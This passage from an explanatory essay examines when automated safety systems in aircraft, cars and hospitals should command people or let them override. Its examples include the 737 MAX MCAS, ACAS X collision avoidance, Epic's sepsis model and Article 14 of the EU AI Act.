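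Pilots also need to know why the machine has acted. Boeing had designed an alert for when the sensors disagreed, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, and Lion Air had not bought one. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, decided it was not a safety issue and planned to correct it in a later update. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the alert among the changes the agency required before the aircraft could return to service.

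An extra message can still get lost among others. The NTSB recommended systems that help crews identify the most urgent action when several alerts arrive together. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) supports this concern with an experiment. People who came into conflict with an automated vehicle over who was in control tended to persist with their original plan and focus on too little of the available information. A system that opposes its operator without explanation may therefore make it harder for the operator to work out what is wrong.

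### How difficult should an override be?

An override should be quick for someone who needs it and unlikely to happen by accident. Designers have tried several ways to achieve this.

| Override | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing through a resisting control | A steering wheel that becomes stiffer | The person is already holding it | A frightened person may push through by reflex |
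| Paddle switch | The switch on an F-16's control stick that stops an automatic recovery | One quick, deliberate movement | The pilot must be conscious and know the switch |
| Pedal or steering input | Pressing hard on the accelerator during automatic braking | The driver needs no extra control | A driver who presses the wrong pedal cancels the braking |
| Listed exception | Disregarding a TCAS command because of a stall warning | Crews can learn it in advance | The list may not cover a new kind of fault |
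| Logged exemption | A doctor giving a reason to a pharmacist | Somebody else can check the reason | Too slow when only seconds remain |

The first three suit emergencies because they use a hand or foot that is already in place. The last two are better at preventing considered but mistaken overrides, because they make people compare their reason with a rule or explain it to someone. Power plants and most hospitals have time for this, but drivers don't. A car can still record the override for investigators.

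An override also needs to stop the automation without disabling the controls people use to correct it. The 737's cutout switches stopped MCAS but also cut off the pilots' electric trim, which was their easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. A switch that disabled only the automatic commands would have left the Ethiopian crew with a working trim motor.

An override should also last as long as the fault that justifies it. On the MAX, using the trim switch stopped MCAS only until five seconds after the pilot let go, even though the false reading continued. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept the flow reduced long after they should have reconsidered. Where the machine cannot detect whether the fault is still present, it could keep the override in force and remind the person at intervals that the protection is off.

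### Airbus limits and Boeing limits

Aircraft makers disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the limits built into the flight controls. A modern Airbus has *hard limits*. In normal operation, a pilot cannot bank it beyond 67 degrees, load the wings beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g) or raise the nose far enough to stall, however hard they move the sidestick. Boeing's 777 has *soft limits*. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

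Hard limits are useful when a pilot has to climb away from a mountain. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computer gives as much lift as it safely can. With soft limits, the pilot has to pull hard enough to climb steeply but not so hard that the wing stalls.

Soft limits allow for situations that the designers did not foresee. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before the crew regained control. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about 5 g and damaged it badly, but it landed safely. Supporters of soft limits cite the incident as one where a pilot needed to exceed the normal limit.

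An aircraft pulling out of a dive at 3.5 g loses about 40% less height than one pulling 2.5 g. About 1 g supports the aircraft's weight, so the 3.5 g pull leaves 2.5 g to change its path, while the 2.5 g pull leaves 1.5 g. The harder pull also uses up most of the structure's safety margin, since an airliner designed for 2.5 g has to withstand only 3.75 g.

Hard limits depend on accurate data. The ATSB notes that full-authority flight controls, such as the A330's, need correct angle-of-attack readings. If the computers detect that their data are unreliable, they remove some of the limits and give the pilot more direct control. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked its speed sensors. The crew had to fly without stall protection while trying to understand a series of failure messages. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

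Accident rates can't easily settle this dispute, because crashes are rare and the two companies' aircraft differ in many other ways. Pilots also can't infer how each function will behave from a company's general approach. Boeing favoured controls that pilots could overpower, yet MCAS disabled the feature that let them stop nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column.

### Should the machine ever have the final authority?

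Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, argued in a 1997 book on aviation automation that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for safety. American flight rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicle under control in all circumstances, although later amendments accept automated systems under certain conditions.

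Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the machine should sometimes take control without asking. They start with a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking ahead. The computer may make mistakes about both the traffic and the driver. Let s be the chance that it recognises the danger, d the chance that it then recognises that the driver is not braking, and r the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

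chance that a warning prevents the accident = s × d × r

chance that automatic braking prevents it = s × d

Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning on this measure, because r is never more than 100%. Suppose s is 95%, d is 99% and r is 80%. Out of 100 dangerous situations with an inattentive driver, a warning would prevent about 75 accidents and automatic braking about 94.

Automatic braking and warnings are equally likely to be triggered by a danger that does not exist, but Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that needless braking does more harm than a needless warning. Their formulas do not weigh this extra harm against the accidents prevented. In the example, automatic braking prevents 19 more accidents than warnings do. If the computer also responds to 100 harmless situations, braking is better overall as long as the extra harm from each needless activation is less than about 19%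 of the harm from an accident.

They then consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer could warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection can prevent the accident even if the driver doesn't change their mind. But if the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, whereas soft protection allows it with some extra force.

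This second case is harder for the computer because it has to infer what the driver intends, for example from more frequent glances in the mirror. In the first case, it only has to detect whether the driver is pressing the brake.

In a driving simulator study by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does something they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might be less accepting of a real one.

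The argument is also limited because it assumes that errors are independent, when a single fault can both make the machine wrong and make people less able to correct it. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor triggered MCAS and also set off false warnings that made it hard for pilots to recognise what MCAS was doing.

#### Deciding whether to stop a take-off

Inagaki had earlier applied similar reasoning to an engine-failure alarm during take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed, *V1*, above which the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. The crew should stop if an engine fails well below V1 and continue if it fails above V1. If it fails just below V1, they may not have enough time to decide.

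Suppose V1 is 145 knots, the aircraft gains 3.5 knots every second, and the alarm sounds at 140 knots, 1.4 seconds before V1. A pilot who needs three seconds to start braking would begin at about 150 knots. With braking at 0.3 g, the aircraft would need about 630 feet more runway than if the pilot had acted at V1. An automatic system that acted within half a second would start braking at about 142 knots.

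Inagaki compared the expected losses of different ways of responding, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who hesitate. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the machine should have authority throughout the take-off. The pilot can decide when there is time, but close to V1 the machine may need to decide. He added that if regulators want the pilot to keep authority throughout, the cockpit should display "go" or "abort" and not just report an engine failure. The pilot would then not need time to choose, but would still need time to react.

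The analysis treats final authority as something to be decided for particular seconds of a flight, but it doesn't prove that any existing system is good enough to have that authority. A false engine alarm just below V1 could make the machine brake hard from high speed with two working engines, so the result depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how well the machine can assess conditions such as a wet runway or a burst tyre.

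### Who answers for the harm?

Billings argues that a person who is responsible should have authority. By the same reasoning, a person who loses that authority to a rule or a machine should also be relieved of the responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan similarly think it may be unwise to blame an operator who formally had full authority but too little time to use it.

When a system fails, blame often falls on whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission recognised that the operators had made serious mistakes, but it also criticised their training, the control room, the companies involved and the regulator.

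A formal right to override is a weak reason to hold somebody responsible. The person must also have been able to recognise the error, known how to stop the machine and had time to do it. The Lion Air pilots had cutout switches, but Boeing had not told them about the system they needed to stop. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said there was a gap between the assumptions used to approve the aircraft and what the crews experienced. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight.

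When a pilot obeys a wrong TCAS command, the people who designed the system and made its commands mandatory are responsible, as is any maintenance company that ignored repeated reports of faulty readings. The pilot would be at fault only for ignoring a clear exception, such as a simultaneous stall warning.

By contrast, a pilot who refuses a correct command without a recognised reason has taken the decision back and should answer for it, along with the airline if it failed to train its crews. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the aircraft records what the sensors measured, what the system commanded and what the pilot did. A company that wants to rely on people to override its system should have to show, through tests with realistic faults and ordinary operators, that they can do so in time.

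## What changes when alerts come from optimised or learned models?

Engineers can trace a wrong TCAS command to a rule someone wrote. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, described how aircraft may move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the best command for every situation, so no hand-written rule determines the manoeuvre. Other alerts come from models that learn from past cases, such as hospital software that estimates which patients are about to become dangerously ill. Either method can produce fewer false alarms than hand-written rules, but only if the aircraft or patients resemble those it was designed for.

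### How ACAS X decides when to command

Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that TCAS has so many interacting rules that a small change can affect collisions and alerts in hard-to-predict ways. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that has a score, in each situation, for every possible command and for giving none. The system chooses the option with the best score.

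The airliner version, ACAS Xa, defines a situation by the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous command and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The designers assume that the other aircraft may randomly climb faster or slower, and that pilots vary in how long they take to respond. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to giving a command, strengthening it or reversing it.

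The computer then fills in the table by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for a command. A command now would leave a 0.01% chance of collision, so its average penalty is 10 + 1 = 11 points. If the system waits five seconds, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will level off and no command will be needed. Otherwise the system will have to give a later command, which leaves a 0.5% chance of collision and has an average penalty of 10 + 50 = 60 points. The average penalty for waiting is therefore 6 points, so the computer enters "wait" in the table. If the later command left a 2% chance of collision, the average penalty for waiting would be 21 points and the computer would enter "command now".

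This kind of delay can occur when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, because it may soon become clear which will pass above the other. The table also gives no command when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. A pilot therefore can't take the absence of a command as proof of safety.

ACAS X also allows for errors in its measurements. TCAS uses a single estimate of the other aircraft's position, while ACAS X uses several possible positions and weights the costs by how likely each one is.

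People choose the penalties used to optimise the alerts. A higher penalty for alerting means fewer interruptions but more risk. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, describe 15 months of adjusting and retesting to find a balance.

### Fewer alerts, and slightly fewer collisions

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports Lincoln Laboratory simulations that compared a prototype of ACAS Xa with the current version of TCAS. The first three rows show near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters.

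| Measure | Encounters simulated | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions, first set | 6.0 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| Near collisions, second set | 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| Near collisions, third set | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Total alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Total reversed commands | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

If 1% of TCAS alerts were true, and ACAS Xa gave half as many alerts but kept all the true ones, about 2% of its alerts would be true. That would be an improvement for crews, but most of the commands they must obey would still be unnecessary. The FAA says in its guidance that ACAS Xa gives fewer resolution advisories while reducing the risk of collision by an equivalent amount, which is a more modest safety claim than the simulations suggest.

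Averages over millions of encounters can hide rare failures, so the researchers also searched for them. They let a search algorithm control how the simulated aircraft moved and rewarded it for finding likely near collisions. In tests of an earlier prototype, it found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. The algorithm was designed to make the system fail, so this figure is not a failure rate. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. The system reversed its command too late.

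ACAS Xo, an optional addition, gives the system some of the context that TCAS lacks. A crew approaching a parallel runway can select an aircraft they have in sight, and the system then stops giving alerts about that aircraft but still protects them from others.

ACAS Xa is now legal but optional on both sides of the Atlantic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the current TCAS, and excludes unmanned aircraft. EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, had recommended the change in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), but had not yet assessed ACAS Xo for European airspace. EASA also noted that the technical standard was being revised to include an algorithm change tested for European traffic. An optimised system may need this kind of local testing wherever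 traffic differs from what its designers modelled.

It is unclear how many airliners use ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness says it is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but the NTSB said in its 2026 report on the Washington collision that no airline was using it.

### Neural networks for drones

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can command turns as well as climbs and descents. Its five options for turns are no alert, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. *Reluplex* (2017) gives the size of the ACAS Xu table as more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for aircraft electronics.

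Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the formula's results closely match the examples. According to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), 45 small networks took up 2.4 megabytes, less than 1/800 of the space the table needed.

The networks only approximate the table, though, and no finite set of tests can cover every distance, angle and speed. *Reluplex* introduced a program that can prove a statement about a whole range of inputs. It searches for a counterexample, such as a distant aircraft that triggers an unnecessary turn. If it shows that there is none, the statement is true throughout the range. The researchers used it to check, for example, that the networks did not command strong turns when there was plenty of time.

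Another method is to round every measurement to a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The number of possible inputs is then finite, so a computer can check them all.

Most of these proofs concern one decision at a time. But a drone receives new commands as its position changes, and commands that each look reasonable could together cause a collision, for example by turning it left and then back to the right. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole sequence by working backwards from collisions to find out whether the networks' own commands could have led to them.

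The networks could fail to prevent a collision even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly and another aircraft that flies straight. Failure under such easy conditions is strong evidence against the networks, whereas a proof of safety would have been much weaker evidence for them, because real sensors make errors and real aircraft turn. The result applies to an early prototype, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites earlier work that proved collision avoidance for open-source versions of such networks.

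That paper also describes a way to use a network without trusting it completely. A *safety net* divides all possible situations into boxes and checks whether the network agrees with the original table throughout each box. The drone uses the network in the boxes where they agree and the table in the rest. If the network passed in 95% of a two-gigabyte table, the drone would need to store only about 100 megabytes of it. The combined system always agrees with the table, but this doesn't prove that the table is safe.

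### The same model at a new site

A neural network trained to imitate a lookup table can be checked against that table, but a model trained on past patients can only be checked against patient data. Patients at another hospital may differ from those in the training data.

The model's predictive value can fall there even if it detects the danger just as well. Suppose it gives an alert for 80% of patients who have a dangerous condition and 10% of those who do not. The table applies Bayes' rule to 10,000 patients at each of three hospitals. The last column shows how many times worse a missed danger must be than a needless response for obeying every alert to be better than ignoring them all.

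| Patients with the condition | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Required ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 6.1 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 4% | 25 |

The software is the same, but a mandate that was easy to justify at the first hospital is much harder to justify at the third. Base rates can vary even more. Katz and colleagues report that small private aircraft in the United States have about 160 times as many mid-air collisions per flight hour as jet airliners worldwide.

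If only the base rate differs, an engineer can correct the model's estimates with the odds form of Bayes' rule. This correction is not enough if the model also detects the condition less well, perhaps because the new hospital takes blood samples less often or records them differently. The same can happen at a single hospital over time, which engineers call *drift*.

### A sepsis alert that missed two thirds of cases

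In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

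Epic's sepsis model gave alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 67% of sepsis cases. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the model before using it, which the study had not done.

Even the 12% figure overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had already started treating many of these patients. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. As in the earlier comparison, alerts that prevent no harm do not count towards the benefit of a mandate.

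The pandemic showed how quickly a model can drift. In a separate study of 24 American hospitals, Wong and colleagues compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts from the same model rose by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but staff could no longer rely on the earlier figures.

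Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 results therefore do not describe the current version, and a good result at one hospital would not show how well the model works at another.

### What evidence would justify a binding command?

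A hospital that wants to make a model's alerts binding should first check that the model's probabilities are right for its own patients. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, explains that a model is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out to be positive. Many medical image models are overconfident. An average can also hide serious failures in an uncommon form of a disease, so the hospital should check important groups of patients separately.

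The hospital can first record the model's alerts without showing them to staff. If 14% of 50 alerts are true, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 24%. With 1,000 alerts, it narrows to about 12% to 16%. A hospital that makes the alert binding after only a few dozen cases therefore knows little about how often it is right.

A model is harder to check once it is in use, because a successful alert changes the outcome. If staff treat 100 patients after true alerts and 40 recover before they meet the definition of sepsis, the records may count those 40 alerts as false. The hospital could then weaken a model that is working well. To reduce this problem, doctors can review a sample of cases, and the hospital can watch for changes that treatment does not affect, such as a sudden rise in alerts or in missing test results.

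The model should also be able to *abstain*, which means leaving a case to a person when it has too little basis for a decision. If half of 1,000 alerts are true and the model abstains from 200 unfamiliar cases, of which 40 are true, the share of true alerts among the remaining 800 rises to 57.5%. Staff still have to find the other 40 patients, so they must be able to tell an abstention from a case the model classified as not needing an alert. Low confidence alone is a poor trigger for abstention, because a model can assign high confidence to predictions about kinds of patient absent from its training data. Separately checking whether the measurements fall within the range of the training data would catch some of these cases.

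A simple independent check can help much more. At the second hospital in the table above, 160 alerts are true and 980 are false. If a nurse's examination confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 10% of the false ones, 144 true alerts and 98 false ones remain. Nearly 60% of the confirmed alerts are then true, compared with 14% before. However, the examination would also reject 16 true alerts, and doctors would have to find those patients in some other way. As with voting sensors, the check helps much less if it relies on the same faulty data as the model.

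The hospital could therefore make the examination mandatory and let a doctor decide on treatment. At five minutes each, 1,140 examinations would take 95 hours of staff time, but an unnecessary examination does far less harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

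Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that being aware of the bias is enough. The duty falls on the supplier, while much of the bias depends on workload, training and management at the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people to oversee it, but the article does not require the organisation to make them aware of the bias. Breaches would also be hard to prove, because a court would have to know what an unbiased person would have decided. The experiments described earlier support the doubts about awareness, since pilots who knew that one message did not prove an engine fire still shut down the engine.

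These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as decisions about education or asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

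Under the Act, the European Commission must take the requirements of Article 14 into account when writing aviation rules, but the article does not apply directly to aircraft. EASA has grouped AI systems into three levels.

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1: Assistance | Provides information (1A) or helps a person decide (1B) |
| 2: Teaming | Acts under a person's direction (2A) or supervision (2B) |
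| 3: Advanced automation | Decides and acts with a person as a safeguard (3A) or without supervision (3B) |

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed standards for showing that AI in aviation is trustworthy (NPA 2025-07). They cover levels 1 and 2 of EASA's AI classification. A neural network that told a pilot to climb would fit level 1B, because the pilot would still fly the aircraft. But EASA assumes that people keep full authority at this level, which is hard to reconcile with a command the pilot has to obey at once.

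### Can people override a command within seconds?

A duty to permit override is compatible with a mandatory command if the duty requires only that people be able to refuse. The FAA already takes this approach to resolution advisories, calling for immediate compliance but leaving the crew's authority intact.

The duty would be harmful if it meant that people must be *free* to refuse an alert whenever they disagree with it. A pilot who refused could fly into an aircraft whose crew had obeyed theirs. A supplier could also satisfy the duty by adding a prominent "reject" button, and people might then spend the few seconds they have deciding whether to press it.

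An override of an automatic action may come too late. Suppose a car travelling at 60 mph brakes at 0.9 g for an obstacle that is not there. A driver who cancels the braking after 1.07 seconds, the most common reaction time in the data described earlier, has already slowed to about 39 mph. The override prevents a complete stop, but not the sudden loss of speed that endangers the vehicle behind.

A regulator could accept this under the words "appropriate and proportionate". Effective oversight would then have to come mostly before and after the event, from people who decide when the system may act, examine its errors and can withdraw it from use.
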